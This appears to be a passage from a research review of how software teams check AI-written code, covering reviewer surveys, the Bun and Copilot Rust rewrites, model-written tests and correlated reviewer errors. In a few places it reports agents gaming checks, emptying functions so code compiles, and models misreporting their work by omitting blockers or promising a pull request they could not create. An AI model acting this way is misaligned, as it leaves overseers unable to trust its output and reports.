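The interviewees were mostly senior people with heavy review loads, and one of their repositories contained a lot of old code, which AI tools handle less well. Their experience may therefore reflect review at its most strained, while the survey better represents an ordinary reviewer's week. Agents may also respond to comments more reliably than some people did, though the study didn't test this.

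A broader set of opinions also suggests that the effects depend on the team. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, used a language model to help analyse 3,100 blog posts and Reddit threads about review. They built a causal theory with 67 relationships, three of them contested, in which a team's expertise and review process determine whether coding agents help or harm its software. The theory would explain why reviewers at the same company disagree, but it is a set of untested hypotheses drawn from what people wrote online.

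### Tiredness and lost mentoring

Many reviewers find the work more tiring. In Newman's survey, 56% said code review left them more mentally drained than before, and 24% disagreed. Similarly, 53% said they had less patience and focus for it, and 19% disagreed. While 32% said review interfered with their other work more often, 21% said it did so less often, and that difference could be due to chance.

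Developers ideally wanted to spend about 7% of their time on code review, or just under three hours of a 40-hour week, according to the earlier *Time Warp* research cited in Houck's *What are code reviews even for?* (2026). The median respondent in Newman's survey spent six to ten hours. The comparison is rough because Newman's team recruited only people who had recently commented on a pull request, but it suggests that simply asking developers to review more would be unpopular.

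The most widely reported loss was in mentoring. In the survey, 62% said their interactions with authors felt less like opportunities to mentor, and 19% disagreed. One interviewee described being "just a pass through back to these LLMs". A junior engineer used to learn something from a reviewer's comment on an inefficient loop. If they paste the comment into an agent, the loop gets fixed but they may learn nothing. Half of respondents also found review less valuable for learning new ways to code, while 28% disagreed. Engineers may learn some of this from AI instead, as juniors at Anthropic seemed to, so the survey can't show that they learn less overall.

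### Cognitive debt in the review queue

Reviewers also worry about cognitive debt, their team's loss of understanding of its own code. Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, points out that no engineer has ever needed to understand all of a large system, as long as the team collectively understood enough to change it safely. The danger arises when nobody on the team understands some part of the system.

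Review used to provide a second chance to avoid this. If the author understands a change with probability *a* and the reviewer with probability *r*, independently of each other, the chance that neither does is

(1 − *a*)(1 − *r*).

Suppose authors used to understand 95% of their changes and reviewers 60%. Then nobody understood 2% of the changes. If those figures fall to 70% and 40%, the share rises to 18%, nine times as high. These numbers are only illustrative, and the calculation assumes that whether the reviewer understands a change is independent of whether the author does. That assumption is optimistic, since a reviewer will struggle to understand a change if its author can't explain it.

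Some interviewees said that reviewers no longer had time to learn from the code they read. Others said the code changed too quickly for them to know what else a merge might affect, especially when several unfinished pull requests depended on one another. One said review was their main way of finding out what was happening in the product, so they were reluctant to let an agent take it over.

In the survey, 43% of respondents agreed that review had become less valuable for maintaining an understanding of the code, and 38% disagreed, a difference that could easily be chance. This result doesn't establish that cognitive debt is rising across the company. People may also be poor judges of cognitive debt, as many participants in Oertel's experiment were, because they can't easily notice what they have failed to learn.

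Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, found similar concerns in 76 sources, mostly articles by practitioners. One writer said that review had changed from a conversation between developers into a check on generated code. The loss of understanding stays hidden while the tests pass and shows up when someone has to repair or extend the software. Another writer estimated that a ten-minute fix could become a four-hour investigation. Others replied that engineers have always accepted code they didn't understand, and that AI only makes an old habit worse. People who worry about cognitive debt are more likely to write about it, so these sources help describe the problem but can't show how common it is.

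### Why faster reviews might not clear the queue

Reviewers generally like the help they get from AI. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% said it had made them worse. Reviews had become faster according to 68% and slower according to 11%. Reviewers used AI most often to understand a pull request (79%), while 46% had it generate comments and chose which to post, and 23% let it post comments automatically.

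Yet respondents who used AI more for review, or saw more of its comments, did not report less difficulty keeping up. This held for all four measures of use and exposure that the researchers tested. Respondents who had used AI for review themselves reported slightly more difficulty than those who hadn't.

This could happen even if AI saves every user time. Suppose one engineer has 20 pull requests to review each week and another has ten, and each review takes half an hour. The first spends ten hours a week on review and the second five. The first then adopts an AI tool that cuts each review to 24 minutes, so the total falls to eight hours. A survey taken afterwards would show the AI user spending three more hours on review than the non-user, even though the tool saved two. The heavy workload would have caused both the use of AI and the difficulty.

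Some interviewees' accounts fit this explanation. One built a review agent after realising that reviews could fill eight hours a day. But the correlation also fits less favourable explanations. Reviewers may overestimate the time they save, as METR's developers did when coding. Tufano's reviewers saved no time even with a perfect automated review, and 28% of Newman's respondents said AI feedback was hard or slow to verify at least half the time. AI might also save real time on each review while authors use it to produce even more code.

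The survey can't separate these explanations. The ratings of AI help and the question about keeping up appeared in different versions of the questionnaire, so the researchers couldn't check whether the people who felt faster were also coping better. Non-users were also an unusual comparison group. By then 82% of respondents had used AI for review, and 93% had seen a review bot comment on pull requests they were reviewing, so most non-users had probably been exposed to it too. To measure the effect, a company could give a new review tool to randomly chosen teams and compare their queues with other teams' queues, adjusting for each team's earlier workload.

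Of the respondents, 46% also worried at least half the time that they hadn't examined a pull request closely enough after relying on AI. Respondents had found useful ways to make automated comments more accurate, but the study identified no strategy that helped with this worry.

### The remedies reviewers preferred

In the survey, developers named the remedies they had used or seen, and the two that had helped most. The table lists the five most popular and two others.

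| Remedy | Used or seen | Among the two most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own work before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain the intent and decisions behind a change | 36% | 26% |
| The team documents its unwritten knowledge of the code | 40% | 19% |
| Management encourages or rewards review | 27% | 16% |
| Pull requests must be ready before anyone reviews them | 41% | 15% |
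| Training or sessions for sharing knowledge | 12% | 10% |
| Meetings or messages about review culture | 22% | 3% |

The first two remedies return work to code authors, who are better placed to do it. An author who rereads an agent's change may remove an unwanted feature before anyone else asks about it, and a sentence explaining why the export button needs a size limit could save a reviewer from guessing. Documentation can help both people and agents, though one interviewee found that agents sometimes followed old decisions too strictly.

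The ranking favours remedies that many people have tried. Training ranked low, but most of the few people who knew of it seem to have put it in their top two. This suggests that a company shouldn't dismiss training because of its low rank. It doesn't show that training is the best remedy, because someone who had seen only two remedies would naturally choose both.

For remedies involving AI, the researchers used a Plackett–Luce model, which allows for the fact that people had tried different things. It gives each remedy a worth, *w*, and the probability that someone prefers remedy *i* among those they know is

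*w*ᵢ / Σ*w*ⱼ,

where the sum covers all the remedies that person knows. Having authors run an AI review before asking for a human one came first, with a worth of 0.29. Running several passes or several agents on the same pull request came second, with 0.20. The model therefore implies that someone who had tried both would prefer the first about 59% of the time, which is a fairly modest lead.

These are ratings, and nobody measured whether the remedies reduced faults, delays or fatigue. Reviewers could also favour self-review because it moves work from them to the author. If an author spends 20 minutes to save the reviewer 15, the team loses five minutes, though it may still benefit if the author understands the code better. A trial would have to measure both people's time and track the code after merging.

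### Reviewers at other companies

A survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, suggests that the strain extends beyond one company. Kerner (2026) reports in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* that 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe took part, and 325 finished the survey. CodeRabbit, which sponsored it, sells automated code review and benefits if companies believe that human reviewers can't keep up.

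In the LeadDev survey, 45% of respondents named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 67% said pull requests had grown. Similarly, 60% of Newman's respondents saw overly large pull requests more often. Review cycles had slowed for 38% of LeadDev respondents and sped up for 25%. The agreement on size is reassuring because Newman's study had no such sponsor, although the researchers' employer also sells AI coding tools.

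In LeadDev's survey, 82% of respondents said that developers at their organisation manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before merging it. Human review fell sharply in the records from the company that set out to double its output, but the two results are hard to compare because survey respondents may count a quick glance as a review. When asked about their understanding of AI-generated changes, 58% said they understood the intent but not every detail, and another 11% mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated code as thoroughly as human-written code.

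Sixty-eight percent of respondents also said that reviewers did not consistently know which changes needed closer scrutiny, and only 14% worked at organisations with clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. Only 22% said their organisations tracked defects that reached customers, so many companies would have trouble telling whether less thorough review was doing harm.

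LeadDev also asked who should answer for a change that one agent writes, another reviews and an automated system merges. Of the respondents, 48% chose the person who requested the change and 14% chose the person who approved it. That would put most of the responsibility on authors, even though Newman's respondents were finding authors less able to explain their changes.

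## Practitioners' reports and the dispute over reading every change

Surveys can show how common a problem is, but engineers' own accounts are better at showing how someone checked a large piece of AI-written work. Two of the most detailed accounts from 2026 describe moving an existing program into Rust, a programming language that rules out many common memory errors. In both cases, people merged the new code without reading all of it.

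### Bun's move to Rust

Bun, a program for running and packaging JavaScript code, is downloaded over 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote the first version in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves, and had grown tired of the resulting crashes and leaks. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated the whole program into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Anthropic had bought Bun five months earlier, so Sumner works for the company that sells Claude. He used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

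Sumner made the main decisions before Claude wrote any code. He chose to translate everything at once and to keep the new code close enough to the old for his team to recognise. About three hours of discussion with Claude produced a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust. After a trial on three files, he set the agents to work on all 1,448, with about 64 copies of Claude running at peak.

For each piece of work, one copy of Claude wrote the code and at least two others, which saw the change but not the author's reasoning, looked for reasons it was wrong. In one example Sumner gives, the new code released a block of memory that another part of the program was still using. The code compiled and looked reasonable, but a reviewing copy found that the program would release the same memory twice.

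The compiler, which turns code into a program that a computer can run, also checked the code, and at one stage it reported about 16,000 errors for the agents to fix. Bun's tests came next, which make almost 1.4 million individual checks on Linux. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new version after every test had passed on every operating system and he had confirmed that the agents hadn't skipped any.

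The agents needed supervision. Early on, several ran commands that interfered with one another's work. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, some replaced difficult functions with empty ones. He generally corrected the instructions instead of repairing the code by hand. He also compared much of the old and new code himself and checked that the AI reviewers were catching the differences.

By July, the team had found and fixed 19 regressions from the rewrite. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. For example, one necessary line was inside a check that Rust leaves out of release builds, so the feature worked in testing but broke for users. In another case, a placeholder number lowered the limit on how many file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which was too few for some real projects.

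The new version introduced those 19 regressions but fixed 128 bugs that were still present in the last Zig version. Sumner reports that Claude Code has run on it since June and that hardly anyone noticed the change. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, searched his copy of Claude Code and found the number of a Bun version that the project had not yet released, which supports Sumner's account.

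### GitHub's Copilot runtime

Stephen Toub, an engineer at GitHub's owner, Microsoft, led a rewrite of the GitHub Copilot runtime in Rust, and coding agents wrote most of the code. The runtime is the program that runs GitHub's agent, calling the models and carrying out their commands. The team wanted other programs to be able to run the agent inside themselves, which was difficult with the old version (Engineer's Codex, 2026, *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*). Toub (2026) says in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a rewrite of this size was too expensive before agents.

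Unlike Sumner, Toub's team replaced one component per pull request. The old and new components ran together, and the team shipped 135 releases during the replacement. This approach made it easier to trace a fault to the component that had just changed.

| | Bun | Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | Zig to Rust | TypeScript to Rust |
| Size | 535,000 lines of Zig | over 800,000 lines of new Rust |
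| Time | 11 days | about 14.5 weeks |
| AI bill | about $165,000 at list prices | about $120,000 |
| Engineer's estimate without AI | three engineers for a year | a whole team for one or two years |

InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) mentions automated tests and human review, and puts the number of pull requests at 128. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, points out that no person read all 800,000 lines. The pull requests averaged over 6,000 lines each. At 500 lines an hour, a fast pace for careful reading, a reviewer would need more than 12 hours to read one of average size.

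Jovanović also corrects GitHub's publicity, which credited "just one engineer and a team of agents". Toub's teammates reviewed the work and built the parts that connect the runtime to other programs. Toub spent about three weeks on it, and the AI bill doesn't include that time.

The estimates of how long the work would have taken without AI are guesses by the people who led it. Sumner says that his team would never have spent a year on the rewrite and would have kept fixing the bugs one by one. AI therefore made the project possible, but it didn't save Bun three years of planned work.

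### Why a rewrite is unusually easy to check

In a rewrite, the old program serves as a specification. Engineers can give both versions the same input and compare the results, without writing down what the program should do. In a smaller port that Willison cites, a developer moved part of a JavaScript engine from C++ to about 25,000 lines of Rust in two weeks, and required byte-for-byte identical output from the two versions.

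Suppose the new program behaves differently on a fraction *p* of inputs. The chance that *n* randomly chosen comparisons all miss the difference is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

With 30,000 comparisons, a difference that affects one input in 10,000 has about a 5% chance of going unnoticed, while one that affects one input in a million has a 97% chance. Comparison therefore catches most common faults but usually misses rare ones, unless someone thinks to test for them. Tests also help only if they can run on both versions. Bun's tests could, because its developers had written them in TypeScript rather than Zig.

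Live services are harder to migrate because customers come to depend on behaviour that no test covers. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) concerns the service that customers' programs use to reach Claude. Claude wrote a first version of the new service's core in about a week, but showing that it matched the old one was harder. Anthropic used the existing service to check the new one, while teams of Claude agents tracked down and fixed the differences.

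New features have no old version to compare against. Comparing two versions of an export button can show that they produce the same file, but not whether customers want that file. The two rewrites are therefore weak evidence that new features need little checking. Engineer's Codex makes the same distinction and warns that agents rewriting an old system tend to miss its hidden behaviour.

They may not apply to every old system either. *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, an essay by the software researcher Arie van Deursen, responds to a Microsoft job advertisement that gave its goal as "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code". Van Deursen considers it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI could modernise a system of several million lines in months. Sumner's port beat the advertised pace, with 535,000 lines in 11 days, or about 1.5 million a month. But Bun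 had extensive tests and an engineer who had written the original, while a government department with a 30-year-old benefits system may have neither.

### When the tests become the queue

*AI has moved the bottlenecks in software development* (Jeremy Miller, 2026) describes a more ordinary maintenance problem. At Miller's small software-tools company, which has fully adopted AI, the biggest constraint is now the automated test runs that check each change on GitHub's machines. The team used AI to write many more tests, and one project now has 46 sets of automated checks and another has 32, while GitHub limited the number of machines available.

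Many of the tests are slow because they start databases and other services. AI also helps users report obscure faults, which often need new resource-intensive tests. Miller now runs some tests on his own computer when a change seems low-risk, and is considering running only the checks relevant to each pull request.

His energy is another limit. Switching between tasks, reviewing code and making decisions quickly enough to keep the agents busy tires him sooner, and he takes more breaks than he used to. His computer can run more agents than he can keep up with. This is one person's experience, but it fits the surveys in which engineers reported doing less work and finding it more tiring. His experience also shows that adding tests isn't enough to eliminate a team's review queue, because the tests can form a queue too.

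### Should anyone have to read the code?

StrongDM, a security software company, has a rule that people must not review the code. It relies on tests and simulated use to decide whether a change is good enough.

This rule is more defensible than it first sounds, because reading is an unreliable check. In Tufano's experiment, the median reviewer found only half of the planted problems. Most of Bun's regressions came from lines that looked correct, so a person comparing the two versions could easily have missed them. A team can rerun tests after every change and add a permanent test for each fault that users find.

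Reading every change also limits how much a team can produce. OpenAI describes a product that agents built from scratch, which reached about a million lines of code in five months. Three engineers directed the agents, and each merged an average of 3.5 pull requests a day. At roughly 670 lines per pull request and a reading speed of 500 lines an hour, each engineer would have needed nearly five hours a day to read the changes they merged.

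But tests find only the faults their authors imagined, and simulations find only those the simulated users run into. Agents can also satisfy a check without doing the job, as they did when they emptied Bun's functions to make the code compile. A team can make this harder by hiding some of the tests from the agents. Hidden tests still won't help anyone understand the program, and they may miss a security hole that no simulated user tries to exploit. Sumner read much of Bun's new code and Toub's colleagues reviewed theirs, so neither rewrite shows what happens when people read none of the code.

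Houck, who works at DX, defends human review for benefits other than finding bugs, such as spreading knowledge of the code and teaching junior engineers. He blames much of the present strain on old habits. In a 2016 Microsoft study of 911 developers, only 26% said they always wrote a detailed description of the code they wanted reviewed. Houck would start with smaller changes, better explanations and protected time for reviewers, and let AI handle routine checks.

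Better habits may not be enough, given the volumes of code Houck himself reports. At Meta, the amount of code in each pull request rose by 106% in a year, and the number of pull requests per developer rose by 51%. If both figures cover the same changes, the amount of code to review per developer roughly tripled (2.06 × 1.51 ≈ 3.1).

In *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code*, Laycock (2026) accepts that all the benefits Houck describes matter but asks why a team should wait until review to get them. Laycock, chief technology officer at the software consultancy Thoughtworks, argues that engineers need to understand systems rather than diffs. She would have engineers discuss alternatives before anyone builds one, and have juniors learn by working alongside experienced colleagues. Automated tests would enforce the main design rules. People would still review exceptional changes, such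 as a new architecture, a sensitive security boundary or anything the team felt unsure about.

Her proposal would improve the timing of many conversations. If two engineers agree to limit the size of an export before an agent builds it, they avoid arguing about a finished design. However, they can't know from that conversation what the agent will write. It might keep to the limit but also save a copy of every customer's data where anyone can read it. Reviewing only the exceptions also requires a team to recognise them, and most of LeadDev's respondents said reviewers couldn't do so consistently. Some teams may be moving away from what Laycock recommends, since Newman's respondents tended to report discussing design less in advance.

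Houck and Laycock both want people to examine risky changes and want to automate routine checks, and both worry about teams losing their understanding of the code. They disagree about whether an ordinary change should need a human reader by default. No trial has compared the two approaches. Houck's argument is strongest on teams where reviewers ask questions and explain things, and much weaker where they approve half of all pull requests without comment.

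Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, thinks that much of the advice on review comes from people in very different situations. He would decide how closely to review a change by asking how much damage it could do, how long the code will last and how many people need to understand it. The earlier rule for deciding whether a check is worthwhile can include all three:

*pdL* + *K* > *c*,

where *pdL* is the expected cost of the faults that a check would catch, *c* is the cost of the check, and *K* is the time that colleagues later save because someone understood the code. Take a 5% chance of a fault and a check that finds half of all faults. If a missed fault in a prototype costs an hour and nobody else will use the code, the check is worth 90 seconds. If a missed fault in a payment system costs 200 hours, it is worth five hours even before counting *K*.

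These quantities are hard to estimate because teams have to do it before they know what is wrong. Bun's placeholder was a single number in a huge change, and few people would have marked it as dangerous. Osmani's approach is still the most useful of the four, because it gives a team a reason to read some changes closely and skim others. But prototypes turn into products, so the approach depends on someone revisiting the decision when a weekend experiment gains paying customers.

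### Which claims recur

A July 2026 analysis of 3,100 practitioner texts from 2025 and 2026 by Agarwal and colleagues shows how widely these arguments have spread. Practitioners usually start from the claim that agents produce code faster than people can review it. They most often describe reviewers responding by reading less closely. They also repeatedly claim that polished code makes reviewers less wary, that reviewers struggle when nobody can explain why the code exists, and that heavy review loads reduce their motivation.

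Together, several claims imply that review gets worse over time, because engineers who read less carefully learn less about the code and so review the next change less well. Practitioners also warn that reviewers who concentrate on design may lose their understanding of the details even when they pay close attention. If so, the shift towards higher-level review that Newman's respondents reported would have a hidden drawback.

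Practitioners disagree about whether fully automated review makes code better or more secure. Some say it catches real faults, while others say it misses the important ones and raises false alarms. They also disagree about whether formal review rules cause delays. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that requiring a person to approve every change slows a team down, while requiring this only for risky changes speeds it up. Their suggestion supports both Laycock and Osmani, but it is untested, like the rest of the theory.

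In their own GitHub data, projects merged over half of agents' accepted pull requests without human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 that share had fallen close to the rate for human-written ones, about 14%. Projects seem to have become more careful with agents' work, contrary to one popular story. But for 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had started the agent, compared with 21.5% for human-written ones. Whether agents' work gets more or less independent review than people's depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author.

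A claim can recur because it is true or because writers repeat one another. The researchers also paired each web search with one for the opposite view, so the balance of opinion in their collection partly reflects how they searched. Language models may have written some of the texts.

### Who writes these accounts

Most of the people quoted here have a commercial interest in the subject. Sumner works for Anthropic and Toub for Microsoft, and OpenAI's account promotes its own agent. Houck's employer sells measurement tools, and Laycock's sells advice on how to build software. These interests don't make their accounts false, and Sumner's is unusually frank about regressions and false starts. Miller's complaints are somewhat more credible because he likes the tools and wants his company to grow with them.

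Osmani draws on several vendors' datasets and finds it reassuring that they agree, but warns that Faros AI and CodeRabbit both sell products in this market, which makes their agreement less reassuring. The Faros AI dataset covers 22,000 developers and shows a 31.3% rise in pull requests merged without any review as teams used more AI.

Early adopters are also unusual engineers. GitClear, another of Osmani's sources, found that daily AI users produced about four times as much code as non-users, but only about 12% more than they had produced a year earlier. Most of the fourfold difference therefore came from who the users were. The same caution applies to Bun, because the person directing the agents had written the program's first version alone in a year.

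Companies rarely write about their failed projects. Suppose 30 companies attempt a large rewrite with AI and ten succeed. If eight of the ten successful companies publish an account and only two of the other 20 do, 80% of the published accounts will describe a success, although two-thirds of the attempts failed. Engineer's Codex also cites rewrites at Shopify, X and Discord, all of which the companies chose to announce. To estimate how often such projects succeed, researchers would need a list of rewrites that companies registered before starting, including any they later abandoned.

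## Ways of checking AI-written code

A team that no longer reads every change still has to check its code. Usually, the team first limits the size of a change, then runs tests and static analysis on it. The author then reads the change, an automated reviewer and then a human reviewer check it, and the team monitors it once customers have it. Adding another check helps only if it catches faults that the others miss.

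### Limits on size

Limiting the size of pull requests makes it possible for reviewers to read them carefully. At 500 lines an hour, a reviewer can finish a 400-line pull request in 48 minutes. Overly large pull requests were the most common problem in the survey by Newman and colleagues. The evidence for size limits consists mostly of such complaints and calculations, rather than counts of the faults that reviewers missed.

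A limit on the size of pull requests also doesn't reduce the total amount of code to read. An agent can split a 4,000-line feature into ten pull requests, and reviewers can then miss faults that arise only when the changes are combined. Suppose one pull request saves customers' exported files in a shared folder, and a week later another makes that folder public so that customers can see their profile pictures. Each change looks harmless on its own, but together they make the exported files public.

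### Tests and static analysis

Static analysers are good at finding mechanical mistakes. One could have flagged Devin's undefined variable in Firecrawl before anyone merged the code. But an analyser can't infer that a shop meant to charge for delivery on an order of exactly $50. A test can check whether the code does so if someone has specified the correct result.

Increasingly, the agent that wrote the code also writes the tests. If it misreads "orders over $50 ship free" as including an order of exactly $50, it may write a test that checks for free shipping at $50. The code will pass that test because both contain the same mistake.

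In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how often this happens. Five models wrote solutions to three sets of Python exercises, and the researchers kept only the hardest-to-catch faulty solutions for each task. The same model then wrote tests, either later in the same conversation or in a fresh one that contained only the task description. A test counted as detecting the fault if it failed on the faulty solution and passed on a correct one.

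Tests written in the same conversation as the code caught about 14% of the faults, and tests written from the description alone caught about 25%. When the researchers gave a model both the description and the code in a fresh conversation, it did little better than with the code alone, so the models seem to have relied mainly on the code. Prompting them to reason step by step didn't close the gap. Most of the models were small or cheap and the faults were deliberately difficult, so the difference between the two percentages is more informative than either one alone.

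A team could easily overlook the difference because, for every model, both sets of tests ran at least 95% of the lines on average, which many teams would consider thorough. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) also found that when models wrote tests from buggy code, coverage was only weakly related to the number of bugs the tests caught. Running a line shows that it doesn't crash, but the test must also expect the right result to catch a wrong one.

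Other experiments had similar results. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), only about 3% of the tests that models wrote after seeing buggy code detected the bug, by failing on the buggy version and passing on the fixed one. A large set of tests might still include one that did. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), models received inputs that triggered the faults and a description of the intended behaviour, but the corrected tests still caught at most about 30% of the faults.

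*LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Model-written tests caught 69% of 29 real bugs, while the projects' existing tests caught 17.2%. The model had relevant context from each project, and the researchers studied tests written when someone fixes a bug. The existing tests were general-purpose, and bugs that such tests catch early are less likely to end up in a collection of historical bugs. The comparison therefore favours the model, but it suggests that models are useful for writing tests that catch a known bug if it returns.

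The easiest improvement is to have a model write the tests from the specification in a fresh session, before it writes the code. Someone should still check the expected results, since a model can misread the specification both when it writes the tests and when it writes the code.

### The author's own reading

The engineer who asked for a change knows its purpose, so they are well placed to notice a feature nobody requested or a fix to the wrong problem. In a survey by Newman and colleagues, reviewers ranked self-review by these engineers as the most helpful remedy. But engineers are less likely to notice faults that come from their own misunderstanding of the task. They also tend to find fewer faults in code produced with a model than in code they wrote themselves, as an experiment by Oertel and colleagues showed.

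Engineers who submit AI-written code need to read the code and the test results, because an agent's summary of its own work is weak evidence. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that, in two tests, its new GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as missing files, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that said it would move some changes into a separate pull request. When the reviewer asked where the pull request was, the agent replied that it couldn't create one.

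Some projects have made it a rule that contributors read AI-written code before submitting it. From 15 to 28 August 2026, the developers of Debian, a free operating system produced by volunteers, voted on the use of language models, according to Debian's *General Resolution* (2026). They rejected a ban. The winning text, quoted in Slashdot's *Debian Decides*, expects contributors to "understand, review, test, and, where appropriate, modify" AI output before submitting it. It encourages them to disclose their use of AI but doesn't require it.

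Debian's rule makes the author responsible for the code but doesn't add another reviewer. Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* points out that the people who check Debian's packages still see only the change itself. They can't tell from it whether a model wrote the code or whether the contributor read it. The Linux kernel project goes slightly further by forbidding agents to add the "Signed-off-by" line, which contributors use to certify that they have the right to submit the code. The signature establishes who is responsible for a fault, but a contributor can still sign without reading the code.

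### What automated reviewers add

Zhong and colleagues compared AI and human reviewers using 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, up to November 2025. Developers adopted 16.6% of the AI agents' code suggestions and 56.5% of the human reviewers' suggestions. But the agents made 88,011 suggestions and the human reviewers made 25,673, so developers adopted roughly 14,500 from each group. Developers did not adopt the agents' remaining suggestions, which numbered over 73,000.

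Adoption is a strict measure that counts a suggestion only if a later commit moved the code closer to the suggested text and the change survived into the merged version. Of 383 unadopted AI suggestions that had received a reply, 28.7% were wrong, but in 24% of cases the developer had fixed the problem another way, so the comment may still have been useful. These cases may not be typical, since about 85% of the conversations that agents started ended without any reply.

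Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) used a looser measure in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*. They studied 54,713 comments by three automated reviewers in 341 Python projects and counted how many discussions someone had marked as resolved.

| Automated reviewer | Comments | Marked as resolved |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 45,668 | 72.9% |
| Cursor | 6,778 | 67.2% |
| OpenAI Codex | 2,267 | 54.8% |

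The overall resolution rate was about 71%, far above the 16.6% adoption rate, partly because a developer can mark a discussion as resolved without changing anything. The resolution rates also can't be used to rank the tools, because their resolved comments covered different things. About 88% of those from Cursor and Codex concerned functional defects, while Copilot's also included comments on documentation, layout and alternative solutions, and these may be easier to accept.

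Cynthia and colleagues also read 470 unresolved discussions in which a developer had replied. In 114 of them, the developer had accepted the comment anyway. In 112, the code was intentional, and in 67, the suggestion was wrong. Many of the deliberate choices depended on facts about the project that the reviewer didn't have. Comments that included a ready-made fix led to action 75.5% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the rest.

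In data from Zhong and colleagues, over 95% of automated reviewers' comments were about faults or tidying. When people reviewed human-written code, 31% of their comments were attempts to understand it, such as asking why the author was removing something. A team that replaces its human reviewers with automated ones therefore loses many of the questions that might reveal an unnecessary change. The AI suggestions developers adopted also tended to make code slightly longer and more complex, while the human suggestions they adopted tended to make it slightly simpler.

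To measure how many faults an automated reviewer misses, which adoption rates can't show, researchers have to know where the faults are. For *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had Claude write 30 samples (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) and then plant five errors in each. The best reviewer found about 40% of the errors in an average session, and fewer than a third of its comments matched a planted error. Some of the other comments may have identified real problems that weren't planted. But false alarms are a known weakness, and *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that more elaborate prompts can make models criticise correct code even more.

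### When the checker shares the writer's errors

A second reviewer is most useful when it catches what the first one missed. Suppose two reviewers each miss a share *m* of the faults. The share that both miss is

*m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. If each misses half of the faults and their misses are independent, together they miss 25%. With a correlation of 0.5 they miss 37.5%, and with a correlation of 1 the second reviewer adds nothing.

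The same reasoning applies when one model checks another's code. A reviewer that shares training with the model that wrote the code may have learned the same wrong fact. A reviewer given the writing model's conversation also receives the assumptions that led to the mistake. Most of the evidence on shared training comes from comparing programs that different models wrote.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson asked 27 programmers to write the same missile-interception program separately. Their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with agents. They obtained 48 programs that passed an entry test of 200 cases, then ran each on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the failures had been independent.

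Many of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. The program had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but for a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains them. Agents from several companies made this mistake, in all three programming languages.

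When Ron and colleagues let three programs vote on each answer, the average number of failures still fell, from 387 to 131. Much of the drop came from outvoting one bad program, whose 10,469 failures account for over half of the average for programs running alone. Voting doesn't help when two of the three programs make the same mistake.

A larger experiment found a smaller benefit. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs by 12 models on 224 problems. They measured how much of the possible gain voting achieved:

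effectiveness = (*R* − *r*) / (*R*₀ − *r*),

where *r* is the average reliability of one program, *R* the reliability of the vote, and *R*₀ the reliability it would have if failures were independent. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91 and had an effectiveness of 0.44. When all the programs came from the same model, the effectiveness was below 0.3.

Using different models therefore helps, but less than the number of suppliers might suggest. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different companies choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. The problem may persist as models improve, since research summarised in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) found that more capable models make more similar errors.

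In Song's experiment, one review by Claude in a fresh session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, and that difference could be due to chance, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. The scoring could also have favoured GPT-5.4, because the program that matched comments to errors looked for Korean words and Claude had written many of its reviews in English.

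On code alone, Claude in a fresh session had the highest combined score for accuracy and coverage, even though Claude had written the code. Song didn't test whether its lead was due to chance. Starting a fresh session made little difference to Claude's overall score, but asking for a second review in the same session lowered it. Song's results therefore support adding a strong model from another company as a reviewer, but not using it in place of a fresh review by the model that wrote the code.

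Models that review code may also be swayed by its appearance. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku preferred its own code to DeepSeek's 75% of the time, but other models judging the same pairs also preferred Claude's over 60% of the time. Much of the preference was for documented code. An agent's neat documentation could therefore make a faulty function look better to a reviewing model from any company.

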